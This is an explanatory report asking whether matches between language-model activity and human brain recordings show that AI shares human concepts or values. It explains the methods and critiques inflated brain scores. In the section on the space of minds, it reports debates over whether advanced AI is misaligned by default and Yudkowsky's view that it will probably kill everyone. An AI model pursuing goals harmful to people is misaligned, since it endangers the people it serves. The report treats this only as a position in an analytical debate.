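# Does the similarity between language models and the brain show that AI has humanlike concepts and values?

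## What does it mean for a language model to match a brain?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Neuroscientists compare the activity inside these networks with brain activity in people reading or hearing the same words. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, trace such comparisons back to at least 2014. Researchers usually find that they can predict part of the brain activity from the model's activity. Some of them take this as a sign that brains, like language models, predict upcoming words. Some writers on the risks of AI go further and infer that the models have acquired human concepts, or at least are not alien minds, an inference that could easily be extended to human values. All of these inferences start from a measurement, usually a correlation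 coefficient, whose meaning depends on what the researchers recorded, what they fitted and what they divided the result by.

### Next-token training and representations

Next-token training teaches a language model to predict the next token in a text, where tokens are the words or pieces of words that software has cut the text into. For the sentence "The dog chased the cat up the tree," the network receives "The dog chased the cat up the" and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. If "tree" gets a probability of 0.05, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that number, about 3.0. Training then shifts the network's internal weights very slightly, so that "tree" would have got a higher probability, perhaps 0.06, for a penalty of 2.8. The same thing happens at every position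 in the sentence ("dog" after "The", "chased" after "The dog") and over billions of words of text. The training needs no labels for grammar or meaning because the text itself supplies the right answers.

Developers of today's chatbots add further training stages, in which they use people's ratings of the answers to adjust the model. GPT-2 had none of these stages. A few other models often used in brain research, such as BERT, learned to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it.

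A language model passes text through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the largest of its family, has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, according to Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*. A token's representation at each layer is a list of numbers, 1,600 of them in this model. At the bottom of the stack, the list depends only on the token and its position. Each layer then mixes in information from earlier tokens, so in higher layers "bank" has a different list after "river" than after "savings". In older word vectors such as GloVe, a word has the same numbers wherever it occurs.

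A single word in a sentence therefore has dozens of representations, and a researcher has to choose among them. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested each layer separately and reported the score of the best one. Picking the best of 48 layers slightly inflates a model's score unless the choice also holds up on data that weren't used to make it. Schrimpf and colleagues did run this check.

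### What the recordings contain

Most of the brain data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of brain cells by some seconds. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing about a million brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* For example, LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) released a data set, described in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, in which eight people each listened to 27 autobiographical stories from the podcast *The Moth*, about six hours in all. The voxels measured 2.6 mm along each side, and the scanner took one image every two seconds, in which time a speaker says about six words. fMRI covers the whole cortex, but it blurs together the responses to neighbouring words.

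Electrocorticography (ECoG) has the opposite strengths. Surgeons place electrodes on the surface of the brain, and sometimes inside it, to find where seizures start in patients with severe epilepsy. Some of these patients agree to listen to stories while they wait. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension*, played a 30-minute podcast of just over 5,000 words to nine such patients, who had 1,330 electrodes between them. The amplifiers took at least 512 readings a second, or roughly 180 per word, so researchers can examine activity just before a word begins separately from activity just after. But coverage is patchy. The standard electrode contacts were about 2 mm wide and mostly sat 5 or 10 mm apart in a grid, and clinicians chose their positions for medical reasons alone. The data therefore contain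 little or no trace of activity between the contacts or in regions without a grid.

### Fitting an encoding model

Researchers mostly relate a language model's activity to the brain's with an encoding model, a regression that predicts a person's recorded brain activity from the language model's representations of the words the person read or heard. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) sets out the general procedure for fMRI.

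A volunteer hears a story in the scanner. The researcher runs a transcript of the same story through the language model and saves the representation of every word at, say, layer 24. The two records do not line up yet, because there are six words to each brain image, so a filter smooths the word representations and samples them once every two seconds. There is also the sluggishness of the blood to deal with. The researcher copies the representations at several delays, so that the signal at second 30 can draw on the words around seconds 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30. The outcome is a large table X with one row per brain image, and for each voxel a column y with that voxel's signal in the same images. The encoding model is then

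y = Xw + error

where w is a list of weights, one for each column of X. The prediction for a voxel is a weighted sum of the model's numbers and nothing more complicated than that.

With 1,600 numbers at five delays, w has 8,000 entries. Six hours of scanning in the data of LeBel and colleagues produced about 11,500 images. Ordinary regression has so much freedom under these conditions that it would fit the noise along with the signal. Ridge regression, the standard remedy, chooses the w that makes the following sum as small as possible:

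(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

A larger λ penalizes large weights more heavily, which keeps the weights closer to zero. Researchers choose λ by testing a range of values within the data reserved for fitting. For example, *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) uses values from 0.0001 to 10,000, after first reducing the representations to their 100 main components.

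The score comes from data not used in the fit. Schrimpf and colleagues fitted the weights on 80% of the sentences and predicted the brain's response to the other 20%. They did this five times, leaving out a different fifth each time. The choice of split matters a good deal because brain images taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. A test image that falls between two training images is therefore partly predictable without any information about the language. To avoid this, Feghhi and colleagues kept all the images from each passage on the same side of the split.

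The steps are much the same for ECoG, with an electrode in place of a voxel. Zada and colleagues fitted a separate regression at each time lag, from two seconds before the start of a word to two seconds after it.

Fitting changes only w, not the language model. Each voxel gets its own w, and a typical scan has about 100,000 voxels. What a good prediction implies about how the brain or the model uses the information is a separate question.

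### Brain scores and the noise ceiling

An encoding model's brain score is its accuracy on held-out data. This is usually the correlation r between predicted and recorded activity, averaged over voxels or electrodes and over people. Feghhi and colleagues instead use R², the fraction by which the model reduces squared error compared with always guessing the average. A correlation of 0.30 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.09, so brain scores from two papers can differ threefold only because the papers use different measures.

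Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings also contain scanner noise, effects of the volunteer's breathing and movement, and activity from thoughts unrelated to the story. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach on the data. One way is to play the same story to the same person several times and measure how much of the signal repeats. Schrimpf and colleagues instead predicted one participant's activity from that of the others, then extrapolated to the score expected with infinitely many others. With this method, activity that is stable in one person but not shared with others counts as noise.

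Their ceilings were only 0.32 and 0.20 for two fMRI data sets and 0.17 for one ECoG data set. For comparison, they cite 0.82 for recordings from single cells in the monkey visual system.

Many papers divide the raw score by the ceiling and report the quotient, which can mislead readers who are new to this practice. In an invented example, a language model predicts a set of voxels with a raw correlation of 0.30, and the ceiling is 0.32. The normalised score is 0.30 / 0.32 = 0.94, which sounds as if the model explains nearly everything about the brain's activity. But the share of variance that a correlation accounts for is its square, so the model accounts for 9% of the variance in the recorded signal. Even a perfect model could account for only about 10% of it with these data.

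Both numbers are correct. The 0.94 compares the model with the best score the data allow, while the 9% describes how much of the recording the model captures. When Schrimpf and colleagues write of "nearly 100% of explainable variance", "explainable" limits the claim to the variance that the data allow a model to predict. Errors in estimating the ceiling also affect normalised scores. If the true ceiling in the example had been 0.40, the same raw correlation would have given a normalised score of 0.75. It helps when a paper reports both raw and normalised scores, as *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* does.

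### Comparing distances instead

A second method uses no fitted weights. Nobody knows which unit of a model should correspond to which voxel, so the method, introduced in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), compares relations between stimuli instead. Suppose researchers give a person and a model the same three sentences, one about a dog, one about a puppy and one about a bank's interest rates. For every pair of sentences, they compute how far apart the two patterns of brain activity are and enter the results in a table. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic form, a square table with the stimuli along both sides and zeros down the diagonal, where each stimulus is compared with itself. The researchers then make the same kind of table from the model's representations.

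Suppose the distances for dog–puppy, dog–bank and puppy–bank are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8 in the brain, and 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 in the model. The measure of similarity is the correlation between the two sets of distances, which here is 0.96. Calculating it doesn't require matching individual voxels to individual units in the model. Real studies use far more stimuli. One of the experiments that Schrimpf and colleagues analysed used 384 sentences, which make 73,536 pairs.

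The two methods can disagree. An encoding model can give heavy weights to a few useful numbers in a representation and almost no weight to the rest. Representational similarity analysis in its basic form doesn't reweight the numbers, so features with no counterpart in the brain lower the measured similarity.

### Which part of the brain?

Many of these studies look at the language network. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes it as a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people, that respond to language whether it is spoken, written or signed. The exact position of these areas varies from person to person. Researchers find them with a scan of a few minutes, in which the participant reads or hears sentences and then lists of pronounceable non-words. The voxels that respond more to the sentences belong to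 the network.

The network's limits matter just as much for the argument about AI. Fedorenko and colleagues report that it responds little or not at all to music, arithmetic, logic puzzles or computer code, or when people reason about what somebody else believes. People whose brain damage is mostly confined to the network can lose their language and still do mathematics, reason and work out what others are thinking. The network also doesn't seem to follow a story, since it responds as strongly to a list of unconnected sentences as to a coherent passage. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, add that it responds as strongly to well-formed nonsense ("Colorless green ideas sleep furiously") as to plausible sentences. They conclude that the network's understanding of language is shallow, and propose that deeper understanding happens when it passes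 information to other systems, such as those for thinking about minds, objects and places.

That proposal is still a hypothesis, and some neuroscientists think the whole brain is involved in language. Encoding models can predict responses to stories in many regions outside the language network. How to interpret a brain score therefore depends on where in the brain it comes from. Schrimpf and colleagues took theirs from the language network, so their scores concern the system that processes words and sentences, not the systems people use to do arithmetic or judge what others are thinking.

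### Two meanings of "alignment"

Researchers use the word "alignment" in two senses. Muttenthaler and colleagues define "representational alignment" as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree, and a high brain score is one example. Their survey also has a section on "value alignment", the goal of building a model that accords with human values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) write in *Concept Alignment* that discussion of AI alignment has concentrated on this goal. A headline about "brain alignment" can therefore sound like news about safety, although the calculation of a brain score doesn't involve a system's goals or behavior. From here on, this report uses "brain match" for any measured similarity between a model's representations and brain activity. It uses "alignment" on its own as AI safety does, for the degree to which an AI system's goals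 and conduct accord with human values or intentions.

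## How does the argument from brain similarity to humanlike AI run?

Few people have written out the whole path from a brain score to a claim about an AI's values. Most start partway along it or stop before the end. In full, it has four steps:

1. A language model's representations predict activity in the brains of people who read or hear the same words.
2. They do so because the brain and the model share a goal, which is to predict upcoming words.
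3. Because they share this goal, they arrive at the same concepts.
4. A model with human concepts also has human values, or at least isn't an alien mind.

Encoding models supply the evidence for step 1, as long as their scores hold up on new data and beat those of much simpler features, such as word length or position in the sentence.

Step 2 is a claim about causes, so it needs evidence against other causes. A brain and a model might match because both respond to the meanings of words, whatever they are predicting. Researchers could test this by comparing models of the same size, trained on the same data but with different training goals. If a model with a goal other than prediction matched the brain just as well, a shared goal of prediction would not explain the match.

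*Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a review on the forum LessWrong, uses a 2023 paper by Guest and Martin to explain a gap in the argument. Researchers reason that if a model works the way a brain does, it will predict brain activity. They then observe that a model predicts brain activity and conclude that it works the way a brain does. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet, when somebody may have washed a car. Guest and Martin add that different mechanisms can carry out the same function, so there may be many ways to predict brain activity without working like a brain. Successful prediction is still some evidence that a model works like a brain, but its strength depends on how many unbrainlike mechanisms would predict brain activity equally well, which nobody knows. The review concludes that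 the data give only weak evidence that brains and current AI systems naturally converge on the same representations.

Step 3 needs evidence about how the model uses the information it represents. People who have the concept of a debt use it to judge who owes what, to infer what will happen if the money doesn't arrive, and to decide whether to lend. A regression may find information about debts in a network that doesn't use it in these ways. Better evidence would come from the model's judgements in unfamiliar cases, or from experiments in which researchers alter a representation and check whether the model's judgements change accordingly.

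Evidence for step 4 has to show what a system does when it has a choice. The step also combines two claims of very different strength, that a model is humanlike and that its goals are good for people. A model could have human reasoning and human faults and still have goals that would be bad for people.

Someone who gives each of the last three steps a 70% chance, assuming that the steps before it hold, should give the conclusion only about a 34% chance by this route, because the chances multiply. The later steps could still hold if step 2 is false. A model might get human concepts from the human text it learns from, or because the world itself favors certain concepts.

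Many people accept one step and reject the next. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, accept step 2 but go no further. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), they argued that brains and language models both predict the next word. But they concluded, in a passage that the commenter namaria quoted on the forum Hacker News, that the models cannot think or understand and "simply echo the statistics of their input."

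### How wide is the space of minds?

The word "alien" in step 4 comes from an older dispute. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces the idea of a space of possible minds to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. Yampolskiy treats every mind as a piece of software and infers that there are infinitely many. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, drew a more worrying lesson in a June 2008 essay. He thought that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, because AIs don't share a brain architecture as humans do. A summary of the essay that MinibearRex reposted on LessWrong compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

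He repeated the point in 2023 on the podcast *Bankless*, comparing the space of minds to a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. In this picture, people are like cars of the same make with the same engine, in slightly different colors.

The size of the space of possible minds is alarming only if AI developers choose from it more or less blindly. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but nearly all published books are readable, because writers don't pick letters at random. The dispute is therefore mainly about how training determines which mind developers get.

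Quintin Pope (2023) disputes this picture in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI doom at around 5%, starts by pointing out that real data with many dimensions almost always cluster on thin strands and sheets, with large empty gaps between them, rather than filling a sphere. Photographs, for instance, are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of colored pixels. Pope expects the powerful minds that people could build in the near future to occupy a similarly small part of the space of minds.

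Pope's main reason is that few learning processes work well. AI researchers have tried many exotic ones, such as networks that edit their own weights, and most of them disappointed. The process that succeeded resembles the brain as he describes it, which learns a model of the environment mostly through prediction and adds a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen whatever behavior led to them. The researchers were mostly trying to build something good at language, not to copy the brain, so Pope infers that evolution and AI research converged on similar solutions because there aren't many others.

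He then argues that the learning process and the data together largely determine the mind that results. One study he cites joined parts of networks from separate training runs into working systems. Another trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. Finally, he argues that powerful AIs learn mostly from human text, which should make them more humanlike than the learning process alone would.

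The two studies show that networks with similar designs and similar data resemble each other, but not that they resemble a brain, which has a different design and gets most of its data through the senses. "Prediction plus some reward" is a very coarse description that plausibly also fits a rat, which lacks many human concepts. The argument from human text is stronger, but it doesn't depend on any similarity between brains and networks.

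Pope was more cautious when others pressed him. Rob Bensinger's post *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence. Bensinger argues that people trust everyday plans partly because they come from human brains, which share a psychology that machine-learning systems lack. Pope first replied that he didn't think a general intelligence could work on principles fundamentally different from the brain's. But when he considered writing up the full case, he expected to find evidence both ways, with a small or moderate advantage for convergence, and he called the implications for alignment murky.

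The commenter dxu asked why anyone should expect a system to make the sort of plans humans make if its inductive biases differ from ours at all. Inductive biases are the tendencies that make a learner prefer one generalisation to another when the data allow both. Pope answered that they differ between people too, and that split-brain patients, whose brain halves have been surgically disconnected, don't have alien values as a result. That's a fair reply to the claim that any difference defeats the argument. But split-brain patients grew up with human bodies, drives and families, so they are weak evidence about how large a difference would matter.

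### Cannell and dxu on shared concepts

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and deep learning, went much further than Pope in the same discussion. He wrote that the differences between artificial and biological networks hardly matter because language models "converge to learn the same internal representations as linguistic cortex anyway," and he called the models "extremely human, not alien at all." He argued that language models and human brains should end up with very similar models of the world because they learn from basically the same data, have similar training objectives, and both approximate Bayesian inference, the ideal way of revising beliefs in light of evidence.

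dxu replied that this argument proves too much. Consider a Solomonoff inductor, an imaginary predictor with unlimited computing power that considers every possible computer program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It too would learn from data about our world, its objective would be prediction, and its Bayesian inference would be perfect. By Cannell's reasoning it should think like a human. Cannell answered that such a machine would in effect recreate actual human brains among its hypotheses. dxu agreed, and thought this made the point: people don't understand their friends by running exact simulations of them. A system could predict human beings perfectly and represent them in a thoroughly inhuman way.

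dxu argued that showing the concepts are the same requires examining the concepts themselves. Cannell said that neuroscientists had been doing this for over a decade, citing sparse coding, a theory about the first visual area of the cortex. In a sparse code, only a few of the many units are active for any one image. Artificial networks can also learn such codes. But dxu was using "internal representations" to mean the concepts a model has learned, and was asking whether human thought has counterparts to them and how closely the two correspond. Statistical similarities in the method of encoding don't settle that. English and Finnish both use the Latin alphabet, but this is very little evidence about whether a given English word has an exact Finnish equivalent.

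dxu's distinction holds against the sparse-coding example. It has less force against a study that compares how brains and models respond to particular words, because such a study does involve content. There the question becomes how fine the comparison is. A measure that separates animals from tools could give a high score to two systems that disagree about what counts as cruelty.

dxu also accused Cannell of moving from a weak premise to the conclusion that AI systems will be aligned by default. Cannell denied that he held this view. He summed up his position in three points: artificial and biological networks converge in their internal representations; "alien thoughts" were therefore never going to be a problem; and neither of these facts is sufficient for alignment. Humans share their representations with other humans, he pointed out, and are clearly not aligned with each other by default.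 He added that agents with the same model of the world but different rewards could end up killing each other. In terms of the four steps, Cannell accepts the third and the weaker version of the fourth, and rejects the inference from shared concepts to shared values.

Cannell and Pope both reject Yudkowsky's picture, but for different reasons. Pope thinks that the region of workable minds is small. In a 2023 essay, Cannell argued that the width of the space of possible minds doesn't matter, because training on text partly copies human minds and so determines where in that space a model ends up. He concluded that this defeats Yudkowsky's argument for misalignment by default but doesn't show that AI will be safe.

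Another participant tested the view by imagining alien children from a distant planet who are raised in an orphanage on Earth, with television, the internet and video games. This participant thought that a language model would be more alien than these children, because everything Cannell says about similar learning and similar biases should apply even more strongly to creatures that evolved and can build an industrial civilization. Cannell thought that the children would become "mostly earthlings in alien bodies," provided that their brains were about as large as ours and had evolved in a roughly parallel way. He considers a mind to be mostly a product of what it learns, so he thinks that learning from human text produces a human mind. The other participant gave more weight to what evolution had already built into the mind. A brain score can't settle the disagreement, because it measures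 how similar two systems are without showing where the similarity came from.

### Language areas and the rest of the mind

Another 2023 post, *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, makes the more general objection that a system can predict a process well without working like that process. A programmer can often work out in her head what a short program will print without going through the machine instructions that the processor carries out. Similarly, a language model could predict what people write without thinking as people do. The post also raises the question of whether a language model that aliens trained on their own internet would think like the aliens or like our language models. Anyone who expects it to think like our language models believes that the training method shapes a model's thinking more than the minds behind the text do.

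A commenter disagreed, citing evidence from brain studies that the models' semantics are quite similar to those of humans, though not identical. Asked for specific papers, the commenter listed more than a dozen. This is the plainest form of the argument from brain similarity, and it goes from step 1 to step 3 without relying on step 2. The commenter even suggested reading the study by Schrimpf and colleagues alongside a paper that offers an explanation of the match other than prediction.

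The reply was that such studies compare language models with the parts of the brain that process language, whereas the post was about human cognition as a whole. This is a serious objection because the language network has a narrow role. A high score in that network could be genuine and still provide almost no evidence about whether a model reasons or makes moral judgements as humans do. The objection is weaker for studies that find a match in other regions.

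One commenter in the thread thought that language models do the same sort of thing as people making snap judgements, and suggested a way to test this without a brain scanner. Researchers could train a person and a model to predict the same artificial sequence and see if they make the same mistakes. The post's writer doubted that errors alone could settle the question, because there are many ways to get something wrong. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* treats errors as more promising evidence, but says researchers should look at which errors the models make and in what patterns, rather than just noting that "everyone makes mistakes."

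In a separate exchange, a commenter who had skimmed the abstracts of several brain studies said they would take them seriously as evidence about AI safety only if the model represented some particular concept really well and that concept mattered for alignment. Being able to "sort of model" brain activity wasn't enough, but the commenter would be interested if one could reconstruct the model's activity from the brain's, or the reverse, without losing any function. The person who had offered the studies conceded that they weren't very relevant to alignment and had meant them mostly as examples of method.

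The first condition is very hard to meet, because recordings as noisy as those from fMRI could never show that a reconstruction loses nothing, however similar the two systems were. The second is easier. Researchers could scan people while they think about promises, harm or consent, rather than while they listen to a podcast that may not mention them.

### Statements from 2025 and 2026

*Language models resemble more than just language cortex* (2026), an article in the magazine *Foom*, still makes the argument. It says that the links between AI and cortex support an interpretation of commercial AI as "profoundly brain-like." Such comparisons are not always meant to reassure, since the article adds that this validates both the technology's capabilities and the risks it might pose for society.

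The finding behind the article supports that interpretation less than the wording suggests. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed language models through training and found that their match with the brain's language network peaked relatively early, while the models kept getting better at using language. The researchers attribute the match mainly to formal competence, which is a grasp of a language's rules and regularities, rather than to the reasoning and world knowledge that people need to use language well. Much of what makes a model useful or dangerous therefore seems to develop after the match has stopped improving. AlKhamissi himself told *Foom* that the models' similarity to the brain is "probably" still improving, but that the researchers aren't completely sure.

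Other recent claims are narrower. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron*, credit language models with a mastery of human language that no earlier computer system had, and attribute it to statistical learning rather than explicit rules. This claim is about language and has no bearing on step 4. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call language models arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available. They object to people who dismiss the models as "just" next-token predictors without naming the capacity that is supposedly missing. Their objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a model that predicts people also thinks like them.

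AI training has since moved away from the method Pope described. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, dxu observed in a comment that developers were turning to reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, and argued that this removes the basis for safety arguments that rely on imitation of humans. That may be too strong, since the models are still trained on human text first. But the brain studies cited in the 2023 threads all predate the change, so they can't show whether a model still resembles the brain after heavy reinforcement learning.

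## How strong is the match between language models and brain activity?

The best-known evidence for the first step of the argument is a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, which compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. It found that the best models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance. That result has not held up well. Other researchers later found that a list of numbers with no information about words could predict the same data equally well. Many studies avoided this flaw, and most of them still find a match, but a smaller one than the 2021 result suggested.

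### The results of 2021 and 2022

In the first of the three data sets, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In the second, five people with ECoG electrodes read 52 separate sentences word by word. In the third, five people in a scanner listened to eight stories of about five minutes each.

GPT-2 XL came close to the noise ceiling on the passages and the ECoG sentences, and reached 32% of it on the stories. Earlier generations of models had typically accounted for at most 30 to 50% of the predictable signal. Models that did well on the passages also tended to do well on the stories (r = 0.63) and on the ECoG sentences (r = 0.50).

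Even an untrained GPT-2 XL, whose weights are random numbers and which has no knowledge of any language, averaged about 51% of the ceiling across the three data sets. To check whether any large collection of random numbers would do as well, Schrimpf and colleagues tested random word vectors of the same size, which averaged below 15%. They suggested that the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, might process language in a somewhat brainlike way even before training.

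Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, used recordings of far more participants, 102 Dutch speakers who each read 120 sentences from a set of 400. The sentences were 9 to 15 words long and appeared on a screen. Each person had one session in an fMRI scanner and one of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active brain cells from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. Caucheteux and King also trained 36 models of their own and saved each one at about 100 stages of training. All the models were trained on the Dutch Wikipedia, so differences in training text couldn't explain differences in brain scores.

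The representations from a middle layer had an average fMRI score of 0.048, against a noise ceiling of 0.060. That is 80% of the ceiling, but only about 0.2% of the variance in the recordings. The raw score is low partly because the researchers predicted responses to single readings rather than averages over repeated ones, and partly because they averaged scores over the whole cortex, much of which hardly responds to language. Untrained networks scored 0.019, about 40% of the trained network's score.

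For MEG, the model's score was 0.041, higher than the estimated ceiling of 0.020. Caucheteux and King estimated the ceiling by predicting each person's brain activity from everyone else's, which probably works badly for MEG because people's heads and brains sit differently under the sensors. A ceiling estimated this way is useful for comparison, but a model can exceed it.

### Larger models and newer recordings

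GPT-2 XL is small by current standards, so researchers have since asked whether larger models match the brain better. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models with 82 million to 70 billion weights, using ECoG data from the podcast experiment that Zada and colleagues described. For each language model, they divided the podcast into ten continuous stretches, fitted the encoding model on nine and tested it on the tenth.

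Brain scores rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size, up to about 7 billion weights, where they levelled off. One model with 66 billion weights did significantly worse than some smaller ones. Larger models are often trained on more text too, so Hong and colleagues also compared four models trained on the same text that differed only in size. The larger ones scored higher than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes.

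eLife published peer reviews with an earlier version of the study, called *Scale matters*. The researchers had picked 160 of more than 1,300 electrodes because GloVe word vectors could predict the activity there, and one reviewer asked whether the study showed only that larger models resemble GloVe more closely. The researchers replied that choosing electrodes with a language model would have been more circular, and that language models predicted the chosen electrodes better than GloVe did. That seems a good answer, but the scores still come from a small set of electrodes known to respond to words. Another reviewer asked for baselines. The researchers added an untrained network, the sounds of the words, grammatical labels, word frequency and GloVe, and the trained models beat all of them. None of these baselines encoded how far into the story a word came.

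Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, asked whether the match also improves with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests instead of just continuing a text. They compared tuned and untuned models of several sizes with the eye movements and fMRI signals of people reading. According to a commentary by Nastase (2025), *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, larger models matched both better, but instruction tuning brought no similar benefit.

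Instruction tuning seems to have made the models worse at predicting the test texts. The supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* reports an average penalty for next-word predictions (higher is worse) of 4.88 for LLaMA with 7 billion weights and 5.38 for Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of it. With 13 billion weights, the penalties were 4.87 and 5.40. Instruction tuning is one of the later stages of training, where developers shape much of a chatbot's behavior. If brain scores barely change with instruction tuning, they are a poor guide to its effects on a model.

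*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen et al., 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested 630 language and vision models with up to 72 billion weights. Language models that performed better tended to match brain activity more closely, with a correlation of 0.89. For vision models, the correlation was 0.53.

The figure of 0.89 is a correlation across models, not a brain score. It measures how consistently the match with brain activity increases with performance, so it can be high even when the match is weak. If three models got 40, 50 and 60% on a language test and had brain scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the correlation would be 1, although none of the models predicted much about the brain.

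The brain data in this study are also unusual for a claim about language, because they come from people who looked at photographs in a scanner rather than reading or listening. Shen and colleagues say that the language results reflect the meaning of what people saw. The study is therefore weak evidence about how brains process sentences, but it suggests that the match isn't confined to reading and listening, which is somewhat relevant to whether models and people share concepts.

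Shen and colleagues also followed models through training and found that a model's earlier brain match predicted its later performance more reliably than its earlier performance predicted its later brain match. This fits the results of AlKhamissi and colleagues in *From Language to Cognition*, who tested models of eight sizes at 34 stages of training and found that brain match peaked early.

### How shuffled splits leak information

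The problem with the 2021 results is that Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which assign each sentence to the training set or the test set at random, regardless of which passage it comes from.

If the third sentence of a four-sentence passage about beekeeping is in the test set, each of the others has about an 80% chance of being in the training set, so at least one of them will be there about 99% of the time. The sentences appeared eight seconds apart. The blood-oxygen response to one sentence isn't over when the next one appears, and the reader's alertness and position in the scanner have hardly changed, so the brain images for neighbouring sentences are similar. GPT-2 XL's representations of these sentences are similar too, because the researchers fed the model the earlier sentences as context. From the second sentence, the regression learns to associate this kind of representation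 with this kind of brain image. Its prediction for the third sentence is then roughly right, even though it hasn't learned anything about how brains respond to text about beekeeping.

Feghhi and colleagues measured how much of the score could come from this. They built a feature that encodes which sentences were near each other in a passage and nothing about their words. It represents each sentence as a list of numbers, with one position for every sentence in the experiment. The number is highest at the sentence's own position, smaller at the positions of nearby sentences from the same passage, and zero everywhere else.

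With shuffled splits, this feature predicted the brain better than GPT-2 XL did in both of the experiments that make up the passage data. The researchers then calculated how much of the language model's success the feature could account for:

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of the simple feature) / (R² of the language model)

Suppose the language model alone has an R² of 0.030, the simple feature alone has 0.025, and the two together have 0.031. Adding the language model to the simple feature raises R² by 0.006, which is a fifth of the model's 0.030, so the simple feature accounts for the other 80% of what the model explains. In the real data, the feature accounted for 81.5% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment, 62.7% in the other, and about 57% for the ECoG sentences. For the stories, the feature's R² was more than 100 times that of GPT-2 XL.

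These shares aren't entirely error. Sentences from the same passage also share a topic, so the feature may capture some of the brain's response to that topic, and these data can't separate that response from the error. But if a list of neighbouring sentences can get a high brain score, a high score under these conditions is no evidence that a model processes language like a brain.

Shuffling also changes which parts of a model look most brainlike. *Brain–Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, discusses an "intermediate-layer advantage", the idea that the middle layers of a language model match the brain best. Feghhi and colleagues found this pattern when they held out whole passages, but with shuffled splits the early and late layers did best. Across the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, the scores from the two methods correlated at −0.93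 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

### What position, length and single words explain

Holding out whole passages, known as a contiguous split, reduces the neighbour feature's score to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also falls but stays above zero. Feghhi and colleagues then tested what explained the remaining score by adding simple features one at a time, in order of complexity.

They started with each sentence's length in words and its position in the passage. Next they used a vector for each content word that stays the same in every context, then vectors that distinguish between a word's senses, such as the mouse on a desk and the mouse in a field. Finally they added a representation of sentence structure, made by averaging GPT-2 XL's representations of 100 sentences with the same grammar but different words. The table gives the percentage of variance in the language network's activity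 that each set of features predicted.

| Features | Experiment with 96 passages | Experiment with 72 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| Sentence position and length | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| The same, plus word vectors | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| The same, plus word senses | 2.60% | 3.98% |
| The same, plus sentence structure | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| All of these, plus GPT-2 XL | 3.19% | 4.49% |

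In the experiment with 72 passages, five numbers per sentence (four for position and one for length) predicted brain activity about 85% as well as GPT-2 XL. With word vectors added, these simple features did better than GPT-2 XL. In the other experiment, the language model did clearly better than the simple features.

If sentence length explains a brain score, the score has little to do with understanding. Word vectors, however, contain information about meaning, so the vector for "dog" is closer to "puppy" than to "mortgage". When word vectors account for part of the match, that part is still a match in meaning, but only in the meaning of single words. It doesn't depend on the ability to combine words into sentences, which distinguishes language models from older systems such as GloVe.

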